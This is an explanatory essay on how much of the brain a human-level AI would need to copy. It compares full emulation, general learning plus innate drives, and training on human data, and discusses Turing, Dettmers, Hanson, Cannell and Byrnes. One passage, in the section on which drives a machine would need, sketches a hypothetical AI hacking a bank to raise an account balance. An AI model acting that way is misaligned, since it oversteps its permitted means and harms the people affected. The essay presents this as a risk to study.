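# Does human-level AI require copying the brain in full, or only its learning rules and drives?

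## What a machine might have to copy from the brain

Human-level AI is a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work a capable person can, including learning new work. The human brain is the only undisputed example of such a system, and people who build or forecast human-level AI disagree about how much of the brain a machine would have to reproduce. Some think it would need nearly all of the brain's biological detail, down to single cells. Others think it would need only the brain's way of learning, plus inborn likes and dislikes to direct that learning, and they disagree about how hard these are to build. A third group thinks a machine can skip most of this and learn from what people have written and recorded.

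### The brain in outline

The neuron is the brain's main working cell. It receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal along another fibre, the axon. The axon meets the next cell at a synapse. *Brain Basics*, a primer from the US institute for neurological disorders (NINDS), explains that the signal releases chemicals there, which cross to the neighbouring cell and attach to its receptors. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and neuroscientists usually attribute a good part of learning to those changes.

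Three brain regions come up often in arguments about AI. The cortex, a folded sheet over the outside of the brain about as thick as two or three stacked dimes, does most of the brain's information processing. The hypothalamus, which is deep inside the brain and about the size of a pearl, wakes a person up in the morning and controls chemicals behind excitement, anger and unhappiness. The brainstem, at the bottom, helps keep breathing and heartbeat going and controls some reflexes.

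The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, a figure that Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced to a study of four male brains. He calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same method on five women's brains and counted 61 to 73 billion, and he found no clear explanation for the gap. The common figure for synapses is a hundred trillion, or about a thousand per neuron, but Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, also lists estimates of ten thousand per neuron and, for one sample of cortex, nearly thirty thousand. So the neuron count is probably accurate to within about a third, while the synapse count could be off by a factor of ten.

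The cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. One count in Nowinski's survey puts another 69 billion in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that coordinates movement. That leaves roughly 0.7 billion, under one per cent of the total, for the brainstem, the hypothalamus and some neighbouring structures. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the cortex as a learning machine that starts out a bit like an untrained network, and the hypothalamus and brainstem as holding fixed rules that come from evolution. If that is right, the fixed part is small, but it may still be complex. A fruit fly's brain has about five thousand times fewer neurons than 0.7 billion, yet *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes fruit flies that court, fight and remember a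 rejection.

### Four things one could copy

A toddler reaches for a glowing stove ring, burns a finger, pulls back and cries. The next day, the toddler sees the ring and keeps away. The brain's individual cells, their particular wiring, the learning rules and the reward function all contribute to this behavior, and an engineer could try to copy some of them and ignore the rest.

A machine might have to copy how the brain's cells work. When a child touches a hot stove, neurons in the finger respond to the heat, others carry the signal to the spinal cord and brain, and each synapse along the way has its own chemistry. In an artificial network, a synapse is one number that multiplies the incoming signal. A biological synapse in the hippocampus, a region that handles memories of recent events, contains a network of hundreds of types of molecules, according to *The intertwined quest for understanding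 biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018), an essay from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Modellers can choose how much of this detail to keep. A crude model treats the neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, while a finer one divides the cell into compartments, each with its own electrical behaviour. None of this detail is specific to stoves, and the cells of a child who has never seen one work in the same way.

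The brain's wiring holds what is specific to stoves. After the burn, some connections in this child's brain have changed, so that the sight of the ring now leads the child to hold back. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. If engineers could copy this child's connections and their strengths into a working model, the model would avoid the stove without ever having touched one. It would also have the child's name for the dog and everything else the child had learned. Whole brain emulation would do this by scanning a particular brain and simulating its cells and connections on a computer. The mapping of human brains has barely begun. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and that researchers had fully checked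 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

The learning rules are what changed the wiring after the burn. They determine which synapses change, by how much, and in response to which signals. The overall layout belongs with them: which regions connect to which, and where the pain signal arrives. The same rules and layout would have taught the child to avoid nettles. A machine that copied only these would begin with useless outputs and become useful through experience, which is what "learning from scratch" means. Steven Byrnes, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, argues that understanding the brain well enough to build something like it is dramatically easier than understanding it in full, and he compares the easier job to knowing how to train an image-recognition network. Plenty of people can do that without being able to explain what any given connection in the trained network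 is for. (Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that learn from scratch the learning subsystem, and the mostly hardwired parts that guide them the steering subsystem.)

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to how good an outcome is, and a learning system changes to increase that number. A burn counts against touching the stove because the toddler's reward function gives damaged skin a low number, even before anyone has taught the toddler anything. An innate drive is a mechanism of this kind that comes from the genes and makes some states rewarding or aversive before any learning. The motivational architecture is the whole set of drives, together with the circuits that turn them into reward and attention signals.

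A toddler needs both learning rules and an aversion to burns to learn to avoid hot stoves. If burns were rewarding, the same learning rules would make the toddler better at finding hot stoves. Without the learning rules, the toddler would still pull back by reflex after each burn but would never learn to avoid the stove. Some drives are also much easier to specify than others. An aversion to burns could be a short line of code connected to a heat sensor. But children also avoid stoves because a parent looked frightened, and a rule that makes a parent's fear matter to the child has to recognize parents and fear from raw sights and sounds.

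### Turing's child machine

The idea of building a machine that can learn, then educating it to an adult level, goes back at least to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. In the last part, Turing considered how to get a machine to do this. He said he would be surprised if the game took more than a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing, and he wanted a quicker method.

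Turing reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He expected to need several attempts, and described the search as a kind of evolution in which the child machine's structure was the hereditary material, changes to it were mutations, and the experimenter's judgement was natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than natural evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

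Of the four things in the stove example, Turing's child programme covers the learning rules, the layout and the reward function, while education supplies the equivalent of the particular wiring. Biological cells have almost no role in his proposal. He noted that machine parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he thought that speed was probably sufficient. He left open how much mechanism the child needed, writing that one could make it as simple as possible or build in a complete system of logical inference. Turing opened that part of the paper by admitting that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He hoped the child would need little innate mechanism, but he had not measured how much it would need.

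Turing defined punishment as a signal that should make the machine less likely to repeat the events shortly before it, and reward as one that should make it more likely to repeat them. These definitions don't require the machine to have feelings. He tried the method on one such machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

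He also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives can be roughly no more than the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. So the machine needs other, "unemotional" channels, through which a teacher can give it orders in some language. In the kitchen, a child who gets burned learns not to touch that one stove. A parent can teach the child much more, without any injury, by explaining that irons and kettles are hot too, as long as the child understands the words.

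### Learning from reward and learning from prediction

Turing's reward signals and his unemotional channels correspond loosely to the two main ways of training a modern network. Reinforcement learning is the modern form of the first. The system acts, receives a number from the reward function, and changes itself so that it gets higher numbers in future. A common version keeps a running expectation of how well things will go and corrects it by the error:

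new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward received − old expectation)

If the toddler expects 0 from touching the ring, a burn is worth −10 and the learning rate is one half, the expectation falls to −5 after one burn and to −7.5 after a second. A refinement, temporal difference learning, also moves each moment's expectation towards the next moment's, so the bad value spreads backwards from the touch to the reach, and then to the first sight of the glow. Stanford HAI traces this family of algorithms to experiments on animal conditioning. The algorithms later influenced neuroscience in turn, and researchers came to interpret the activity of certain dopamine neurons as the error term in the brackets.

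A single number does not show which connections should change. After a bad tennis shot, to take the Stanford essay's example, it is hard to tell which of the player's hundred trillion synapses were to blame. Engineers mostly use backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error. When Stanford HAI published the essay in 2018, it was unclear how the brain does this. Antikythera's *Ourselves*, a book chapter that compares brains with artificial networks, reports more biologically plausible versions of backpropagation since then and some evidence of such rules in the brain, but does not say the question is settled.

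Training by prediction needs no reward. The network receives part of a sequence, guesses what comes next, and adjusts its connections to reduce its error. It can learn from every item in the data, so prediction gives it far more information than praise and blame would. The brain may do something similar, since Antikythera argues that circuits throughout the cortex appear to predict sequences. A toddler who learned only in this way would come to expect heat after a red glow and crying after a touch, but these predictions would not make the toddler keep away.

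Developers first train large language models to predict text that people wrote, then train them further, often with reinforcement learning on tasks. Such a model can't be burned, but it can warn people about hot stoves because its training text contains many such warnings. One of the main disputes is whether this text gives the model, second-hand, what it needs from human drives.

### What is enough and what is necessary

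Neurons communicate in brief electrical spikes, while the units in most artificial networks pass continuous numbers, but this difference doesn't establish that a machine needs spikes. Antikythera points to mathematical theorems showing that larger networks of very simple units can, in principle, approximate networks of complex spiking neurons. These theorems don't establish how much larger the simple network must be or whether any practical training method would find it, so they don't show that biological detail is useless.

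The fact that the brain works in a certain way doesn't show that a machine must work that way too. Stanford HAI's essay notes that mammal brains are still divided into specialised modules after 100 million years of separate evolution, and suggests that AI might copy this "in functional principle, if not in biological detail". That is a reasonable suggestion about what could help. But the essay also calls training from random starting connections a likely infeasible path to more general human-like intelligence, and the evolutionary record is much weaker support for that claim. Evolution had to build brains from living cells, on about 20 watts, through small changes to animals that already worked, so a feature may have lasted for reasons that do not apply to a data centre.

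People reach human level by definition, so we know that the brain's full set of cells, wiring, learning rules and drives is enough, given a body and an upbringing. This doesn't tell us whether any one of those ingredients is necessary. A single human-level machine that lacked one would show that it isn't. Showing that an ingredient is necessary is harder, because machines without it would have to keep failing, and someone would need a good explanation of why its absence, and nothing else, causes the failures.

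What a machine must copy also depends on the goal. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as an emulation only if it produces its outputs through the same internal causes as the original brain, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary fails this test. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. Their minimum for an emulation includes an accurate connectome, neurons modelled in compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting systems of neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how groups of neurons respond. They call this minimum "necessary, but not sufficient", and consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. A machine could do a capable person's work without having anybody's childhood memories, so it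 would take a further argument to show that human-level AI needs what an emulation needs.

### Four views, four remaining tasks

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive depend on which view the forecaster holds, because each view leaves different work to be done. On the full-detail view, a machine must reproduce most of the brain's biological detail, so researchers still have to scan, measure and simulate tissue. On the learner-plus-drives view, a general learning network and a small set of hardwired drives are enough, so researchers have to find the right learning algorithm and a fairly short list of drives. On the hard-drives view, the same two parts are needed, but the innate drives and social values are harder to build than the learning network, so a powerful learner could exist well before anyone knows how to give it human-like motivations. On the human-data view, training large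 networks on human-made data, and then on tasks, can reach human level without copying the brain's detail or its drives, so what remains is mostly more computing power, better data and better training.

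## The case for copying the brain in detail

Few writers defend the full-detail view in full. Some argue that understanding the brain will take a very long time, some that its cells do far more computing than AI forecasters assume, and some that the brain cannot be modelled mathematically. These arguments could all be right even if a machine didn't have to copy the detail, so each still has to show why copying is necessary.

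### Understanding that gets harder as it goes

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that AI would overtake human intelligence in a "singularity" around 2045. They argued that this timeline would require a massive acceleration in understanding "every facet of the human brain". They expected the work to get harder instead, because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more they have to extend their theories. They called this the complexity brake. The central passage, which Kling reprints in *The Complexity Brake*, contrasts a computer's billions of identical transistors with a brain in which evolution and environment have refined every circuit individually.

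Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* describes a calculation by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. Using Moore's law, the steady doubling of what fits on a computer chip, he estimated that it would take around ten million years to work out the interactions among the two million neurons of the visual cortex. Koch also suggested that the brain's parts may come in modules, as they do in electronic circuits, which would reduce the work. If researchers only had to check pairs of neurons, two million neurons would give them about two trillion pairs. If the neurons came in 20,000 modules of 100, and each module acted on the others as a single unit, there would be about 300 million pairs to check, nearly 7,000 times fewer. So how much the brain's complexity slows research depends a lot on how modular the brain is.

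The argument also depends on whether AI has to go through brain science. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* finds three possible sources for the software in Allen and Greaves's essay. It could come from a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate a brain, or an equivalent engineered from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three would be too slow for 2045, so they never claimed that copying biological detail was the only route. They doubted the third route because AI research looked far from the goal and wasn't improving exponentially. That judgement was about the AI of 2011, years before large language models, and is now the weakest part of the essay. AI Impacts adds that the essay gives too little evidence about rates of progress to support any particular date.

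The phrase "evolution and environment" also combines two different things. A machine that learns could get what the environment contributes from its own experience, so only what evolution contributed is a candidate for copying. The limited size of the human genome makes it hard to believe that evolution specified every circuit individually.

### What goes on inside a cell

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, made a more quantitative argument in a 2015 blog post. Kurzweil had estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses on each and by how often neurons fire, and he expected computers to match it by about 2020. Dettmers thought this left out most of the brain's computation. A neuron's dendrites can produce their own spikes, local surges of voltage that amplify signals in neighbouring branches before those signals reach the cell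 body. He argued that a single neuron therefore resembles a small convolutional network, an artificial neural network that passes small filters over its input.

He then estimated the size of each cell's filters. For granule cells, tiny neurons that make up about 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, he used 3 branches × 4 dendrites × 5 time steps, or 60 values. For Purkinje cells, huge neurons in the cerebellum with around 100,000 synapses each, he used 10 × 1,000 × 5, or 50,000. He based the five time steps on psychology findings that people take 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video. After including the connections between cells, his estimate for the whole brain was 1.075 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations per second.

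The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, then at the top of the world rankings, managed 0.58 × 10¹⁵ on a benchmark that resembles practical work. Computers therefore had to become about 1.9 million times faster, which takes 21 doublings:

| Time per doubling | Year in which a supercomputer reaches the estimate |
|---|---|
| About 1 year (what Dettmers called Moore's law) | 2037 |
| 1.8 years (his average for the previous 60 years) | 2053 |
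| 3 years (the pace of network connections between chips) | 2078 |

Dettmers considered a date after 2080 more realistic. These figures are too old to use as a current forecast, but the reasoning behind them still comes up.

He called the estimate a lower bound because it left out gene regulation, signalling between proteins, electrical synapses and glia (brain cells other than neurons), among other things. But it is a lower bound only if a machine has to compute the way he modelled it. He used convolution to represent how charge spreads through a dendrite. He said brain simulations use a method that needs much less computing and is less accurate, but is good enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He preferred convolution because a network that uses it can learn. Nearly all of his total also comes from the cerebellum, although he described the cerebrum as the main driver of intelligence.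 So the estimate could be roughly right for the brain and still be a poor guide to how much computing a person's job requires.

Dettmers reasoned that because brain tissue uses a lot of energy, evolution should have removed any computing that an animal could do without. This is decent evidence that brains are efficient for something made of cells, but it doesn't show that a computer would need the same operations. He conceded that engineers need not replicate everything, and said the real question was how much they must copy. Researchers are trying to answer that with experiments on single neurons and simulated animals.

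Dettmers is still a sceptic, but he no longer argues from the complexity of neurons. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) relies instead on the physical limits of chips, the growing cost of each improvement, and the expense of collecting data for robots. He now describes the transformer, the network design behind large language models, as close to physically optimal. His standard is also stricter than human-level cognitive work, since he requires the machine to do physical jobs as well. He later wrote that an AI model had produced more than 95 per cent of the text, mostly from his dictation.

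### Many parts and no single principle

The brain's design could also make it hard to reproduce, regardless of what its cells are like. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argued that intelligence is a "supersystem" of many interdependent subsystems, each specialised for some job inside the mind. He compared them to the heart, which doesn't chase prey itself but which a person needs in order to run at all. If the mind's parts are like this, a machine that lacks a few of them may not work.

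Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's early failure on "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain intelligence as a single equation can explain many physical phenomena. Researchers chose tools that were useful on their own, such as search trees and neural networks, and left out anything that depended on other parts. Early AI projects had no senses, for instance, and their designers never asked what the senses contributed to thinking. He also discussed the brain region that recognises faces. Evidence from brain damage suggested that this region also helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise, so it may be more than a human peculiarity that an AI could skip.

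These arguments support a complex design, which need not include biological detail. A machine could have dozens of interdependent subsystems without simulating dendrites. Yudkowsky said that AI need not use evolution's methods. He thought designers could replace a part of the mind with something simpler if they first worked out what the part was for, but that they should be nervous about doing so.

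The paper's claim that neural networks were generic tools and not generally intelligent has held up less well. Since it was published, large networks with fairly uniform designs have learned to translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems. Training might be creating specialised parts inside these networks that depend on one another. If so, Yudkowsky would be right about the structure of a finished mind but wrong to expect that people would have to design it.

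### Whether anyone can model a brain

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. By this they mean a machine that equals human intelligence, or copes with the world's problems about as well as people do. The argument of Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, goes roughly like this:

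1. The only way to engineer such a machine is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain is a complex system.
4. So human-level AI is impossible.

They compare the goal to building a perpetual motion machine, and say that getting around the problem would take a bigger advance in mathematics than the invention of calculus. They apply this conclusion to every kind of AI software, including kinds no one has invented yet, and even to machines with the general intelligence of a crow.

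The argument is valid, but its second premise is ambiguous. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in a particular town six weeks from now, because small errors grow, but it can still produce realistic storms. A simulated brain might likewise drift away from the original within seconds and still think just as well. Even two perfect copies of a person would drift apart, and both could still do that person's job. To rule out human-level AI, Landgrebe and Smith need to show that complexity prevents competent behaviour, which is a much stronger claim than that it prevents exact prediction.

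The first premise, that emulation is the only way to reach human-level AI, is weaker. Chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling a grandmaster's brain, so the argument needs a reason why general intelligence is different. The book considers other strategies and rejects them, and one section is titled "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". It came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Language models now hold long conversations on most subjects, and none of them emulates a nervous system. This doesn't prove that they will reach human level in everything, but it weakens the premise.

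If Landgrebe and Smith are right, a machine would have to copy the brain to reach human-level intelligence, as the full-detail view holds, but no machine could do so.

### Copying in place of understanding

The economist Robin Hanson thinks copying could be the easier route. *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* compares what people would need to understand to build a whole brain emulation and to build ordinary AI. Ordinary AI needs algorithms that replace nearly everything useful that a whole brain does. An emulation only needs models of what cells do for the brain, which is to take in signals, change their internal state and send signals out. The models can ignore how a cell reproduces or defends itself. An emulation also needs detailed scans and cheap parallel computers, but both requirements are easier to meet if the cells are simple, so whether copying is easier depends mostly on how complicated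 the cell models have to be.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied to Allen that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Programs that run old console games on a laptop work the same way, by imitating the console's chip one instruction at a time. If the imitation is accurate and the copy of each cartridge is exact, the programmer doesn't need to know how any of the games work. In a brain emulation, the scan corresponds to the cartridge and the cell models correspond to the chip.

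Allen and Greaves compared duplicating a brain to simulating a bird's flight, according to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. A complete anatomical diagram of the bird would not be enough, because one also has to know how the parts behave. Hanson agrees. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he tells the journalist John Horgan that engineers need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why this works at higher levels. They disagree about how hard the cells are to model. Hanson bets that cells are easier to model than whole brains, because their function seems pretty simple in the parts researchers have already emulated, which handle the first stages of sight and hearing. But people do a very wide range of tasks, and he sees no good reason to expect a simple system to cover them all. He attributes the opposite belief, that intelligence is essentially simple, to Yudkowsky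 in their debates, though Yudkowsky wrote nearly the reverse in 2002.

Early vision and hearing are favourable cases because researchers control the input and know much about what the output should be. Cells involved in memory or planning may be harder. Hanson's bet also relied on artificial systems having done only a small range of human tasks, and that range has grown a lot since he wrote.

The writer Tim Lee objected that the brain has no specification showing which details matter, as a console's chip does for programmers. Hanson replies in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that anything whose function is to process signals has to keep them separate from everything else going on inside it, or it would work badly. A modeller can therefore look for the signals and ignore the rest.

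An evolved system can work in ways that its wiring diagram doesn't show. Steven Byrnes, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, describes an experiment that Adrian Thompson published in 1996, in which a computer evolved a circuit of just 37 logic gates that did something those gates seemed incapable of. The circuit behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. It didn't use all its transistors as on/off switches, and some of its parts affected each other through electromagnetic fields or the power supply. Byrnes suspects that brains have similar surprises, and he doubts that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would be enough to upload a person with the same personality. A copy that only had to do a capable person's work could tolerate more errors, though nobody knows how many more.

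Hanson's argument makes copying the brain's biological detail a fallback, whether or not human-level AI requires it. Someone could believe that a machine needs none of this detail and still expect emulation to work eventually if every attempt to find the brain's algorithms failed. Emulation would depend on scanners, cell models and computers, and wouldn't first require a theory of intelligence. It is a long way off, because researchers have mapped so little of any human brain.

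### Building without understanding

Byrnes accepts most of what the complexity brake implies about neuroscience. His example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons that produces rhythms in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. He quotes *The Idea of the Brain*, a history of neuroscience, which says that researchers have the ganglion's complete connectome and decades of recordings and computer models, yet still can't fully explain how it works. The same neuron can behave very differently in two animals. Byrnes says that he hasn't checked the underlying studies. But the ganglion's job is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. More generally, Byrnes proposes that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what that is and why it helps, then write their own code to do it.

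Someone who knew the brain's learning rules could let a machine learn for itself. They would not need to understand what a brain has learned, just as they would not need to understand the connections in Byrnes's image-recognition network.

This is a good reply to the complexity brake, because the brake applies to explaining every circuit. Byrnes agrees that explaining a whole human brain that way could take centuries, but he expects human intelligence to be easier to understand than the nervous system of a hundred-neuron worm. To explain the worm fully, we would have to work out whether each small feature is an accident or helps it in a situation that comes up once in five generations. Human intelligence is a more definite target, a set of abilities such as holding conversations and inventing technology. The reply also weakens Dettmers's estimate, since code that does a circuit's job in a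 simpler way may need far fewer operations than the circuit.

The lobster's stomach is an easier case than the cortex, however, because researchers can record its rhythm and see what the code has to produce. Byrnes describes the job of the cortex as learning patterns, building a predictive model and choosing actions that bring reward, but a programmer who knows this still doesn't have an algorithm that does it as well as a person. Byrnes believes that we already vaguely understand the algorithms and could have full-fledged AI in a few decades, but he calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and acknowledges that many people who know more neuroscience disagree. He also assumes that the cortex is fairly uniform. If it were closer to Yudkowsky's collection of specialised subsystems, builders would have to work out the purpose of each one.

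Byrnes is much less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem. He imagines an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499 others. Evolution would keep it, but there would be no simple explanation of what it was for, and an engineer who wanted exactly that instinct might have to copy the circuit in detail. He doesn't think a machine needs the full set of human social instincts to be generally intelligent, so he thinks this difficulty mostly affects people who want the machine's motives to resemble ours.

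## The case for a general learner plus a few hardwired drives

Proponents of the learner-plus-drives view think a machine needs little built in before it starts to learn, but they disagree about what to build in. Some would include a dozen or more separate drives, while others think one reward signal could be enough.

### The brain as a universal learner

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) argues that "all significant mental algorithms are learned", and that the genes supply only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout, and a small library of simple circuits. This is nearly the opposite of the evolved modularity hypothesis, which the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised. That hypothesis holds that the mind is a collection of specialised programs, each of which evolved to solve a particular problem, such as recognising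 faces, finding food or choosing a mate, and that learning mostly adjusts programs that are already there.

Cannell defines a universal learning machine as one that starts with a learning algorithm, an initial reward function and a prior, which is a preference for some possible programs over others before it sees any evidence. Nearly all of its memory starts as random noise. A designer could build a lot of skill into the prior, but Cannell expects the prior to be tiny compared with what the machine goes on to learn. In his example, infants have basic taste detectors and a simple rule about which tastes are good. Feedback from digestion and general health then refines the rule for years, until some adults like coffee and beer.

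The genome can specify each connection in a brain of a thousand neurons or fewer, but Cannell thinks that for larger brains it describes whole modules and builds each one by repeating a simple pattern. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 200 million neurons, yet he sees no reason for it to need a longer genetic description than any other module. A repeated pattern can still suit some jobs better than others, so this argument limits how much specialised structure the genes encode but doesn't show that they encode none.

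Most of Cannell's other evidence comes from experiments on rewired brains and from the success of deep learning. In one experiment, the hearing region of a ferret's cortex learned to process sight. From the success of deep learning, he inferred that the ideal amount of built-in knowledge is "just a little". A commenter on the article objected that the networks of 2015 needed enormous sets of labelled images or translated sentences, while people learn from far fewer examples, which suggests that people start with stronger priors. This is a good objection to Cannell's inference, since overly weak priors may be why the networks needed so much data. But it doesn't show that people's advantage is innate, because an adult who picks up a new skill quickly has already spent years learning about the world.

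### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes describes the mechanism in more detail in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: 3. Two subsystems*, which he last revised in January 2026. The learning subsystem, as he defines it, makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. It includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum, the striatum (which helps select actions) and the amygdala (which is involved in fear and other emotions). The steering subsystem is basically the hypothalamus and brainstem.

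The genes specify the learning subsystem's learning algorithms, layout and settings, but give it no useful content. Its billions or trillions of values start out random, so its first outputs might only make the animal twitch. Teaching signals then adjust these values until the outputs help the animal survive.

The contents of the steering subsystem come from the genome. Byrnes compares them to business logic, which is code for a specific practical requirement, such as attaching a particular form to every tax return from Texas. If an animal is short of food, its steering circuits make it feel hungry, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, slow growth, and reduce fertility and sensitivity to pain. Other circuits produce goosebumps in the cold or carry out the muscle movements of vomiting.

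Some of these circuits work without learning. Mice apparently have a bird detector in the brainstem, connected directly to a circuit that makes them run away. A mouse that had to learn to flee hawks by trial and error would probably be killed before it learned.

The steering subsystem also trains the learning subsystem. Suppose a hungry animal wanders around and happens to eat a berry from a bush. Taste circuits in its brainstem detect sugar, and because the animal is short of food, the steering subsystem sends a large reward. The learning subsystem then makes the animal more likely to repeat what it just did and associates the bush with food. The next day the animal walks straight to the bush. Once it is full, the same berries bring less reward and it does something else. The genes have to specify a sugar detector and a measure of hunger, but not the bush or the route to it.

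The steering subsystem has no direct access to what the animal has learned. It can't have a rule about debt or soy sauce, because no gene could specify in advance how a person's cortex will represent such things. On Byrnes's account, the desire to get out of debt develops through a complicated interaction between innate drives and what the person has learned. It is harder to explain how genes could make a person care about something as abstract as a friend's feelings, and much of the disagreement about social drives comes from this problem.

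### Why each subsystem has its own senses

Signals from the eyes go to the visual cortex, which learns, and also to the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem. Taste and smell have similar double routes. Byrnes disagrees with David Linden's book *The Accidental Mind*, which treats this duplication as an example of clumsy evolutionary design. He says he would put two sensory systems into a machine as well.

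His reason follows from learning from scratch. A mouse's genome contains a rule to run when a dark shape grows larger overhead, and the rule has to connect to neurons that detect such shapes. The visual cortex may learn to detect them, but which neurons do so depends on the mouse's experience, so the genome can't specify the connection in advance. A detector in the brainstem can be in the same place in every mouse, so the genome can specify a connection to it. But the brainstem can't replace the cortex, because evolution could never have supplied a detector for the smell of one particular tree.

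This explains well why a brain that learns from scratch would have two sensory systems, but it is weaker evidence that the cortex does learn from scratch. A fast, crude detector would be useful to a mouse even if its cortex had a lot of innate structure, because a mouse that reacts a fraction of a second sooner is more likely to escape.

For an engineer, the practical lesson is that each drive needs a detector that works before the machine understands anything.

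### One learning algorithm, many animals

Byrnes thinks squirrels and people run vaguely similar learning algorithms in the cortex, and that they learn such different things mainly because they get different rewards. A squirrel's brainstem might send a reward for burying nuts in autumn, and a person's might send one for gaining social status. He admits this is oversimplified. Squirrels and people also differ in their bodies, senses and brain size, and nobody can swap their rewards to test the claim.

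He offers a parallel from machine learning, where the same algorithm can become very good at chess or at Go. But the program gets different rewards and sees a different board in each game, so this example can't separate the effects of reward and data. Cannell writes that data is in the end all that matters, and that the same learner would become a visual system if trained on images and something like a human mind if trained on the real world in a human body.

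Cannell's claim is too strong. A chess program rewarded for losing would see the same board and use the same algorithm as one rewarded for winning, but it would learn to give its pieces away. In an animal, the effects of reward and data are also hard to separate, because rewards affect which data the animal gets. A squirrel with a drive to bury nuts will spend the autumn handling nuts and digging, and will learn a lot about both. Cannell may still be right that experience supplies most of a mind's content, because a short reward function can have large effects.

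Their disagreement matters to anyone who wants to build such a machine. Cannell suggests shaping the machine mostly through its upbringing, by educating it in carefully designed virtual worlds. On Byrnes's model, two machines with the same upbringing but different drives could end up with the same knowledge but very different goals.

### Which drives a machine would need

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a machine's steering subsystem into categories A, B and C.

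Category A contains whatever general intelligence requires, and Byrnes's main candidate is curiosity. He thinks it has to be built in at the start, because a machine that knows nothing can't yet have learned that exploring is useful. He thinks designers could probably switch it off later. Someone who already knows a lot about the world will look for new information because it helps them get what they want, so a competent machine may not need an innate drive to do so.

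A machine driven only by curiosity could spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and never take an interest in people or technology. So Byrnes suggests adding a drive to pay attention to human speech and activity, and he cites evidence that newborns have something similar for faces and voices. He thinks this would be easy to build, because it only requires a program that can detect human speech with reasonable accuracy. Category A may also include signals that help set up the learning subsystem's architecture, but he says almost nothing about what these would be.

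Category B is everything else in the human steering subsystem. It includes hunger, pain, disgust, awe and the fear of spiders, as well as the social instincts behind love, guilt, loyalty and a sense of fairness. Byrnes puts the social instincts here because some people who lack many of them are still clearly intelligent.

Category C is any drive a programmer might invent, however unlike an animal's. Byrnes's example is a drive to increase the balance of a particular bank account. He thinks this drive would work for a while, then fail catastrophically once the machine was clever enough to borrow the money or hack into the bank. He expects developers to combine a learning subsystem with the drives in A and whatever they want from C, because that is the most direct way to build a capable machine. Such a machine could do the work of a capable person with motives unlike any human's.

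The view that a few drives are enough depends heavily on what belongs in category A, and Byrnes says he doesn't really know. He thinks a competent researcher might get it right after a couple of tries, or that it might turn out to be extremely hard. A neuroscientist might worry about the signals that set up the architecture. I would worry less only if those signals were simple, and Byrnes gives no evidence that they are.

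If those signals turn out to be numerous and specific, category A will be much longer than it looks.

The line between required and optional drives is also blurry. Byrnes counts an interest in human voices as a possible requirement for intelligence and a wish for human approval as an optional extra. In a baby the two may be hard to separate, since a baby who attends to a parent's voice also gets comfort from it. A simple speech detector might replace both, but nobody can be sure without building a learner that depends on one.

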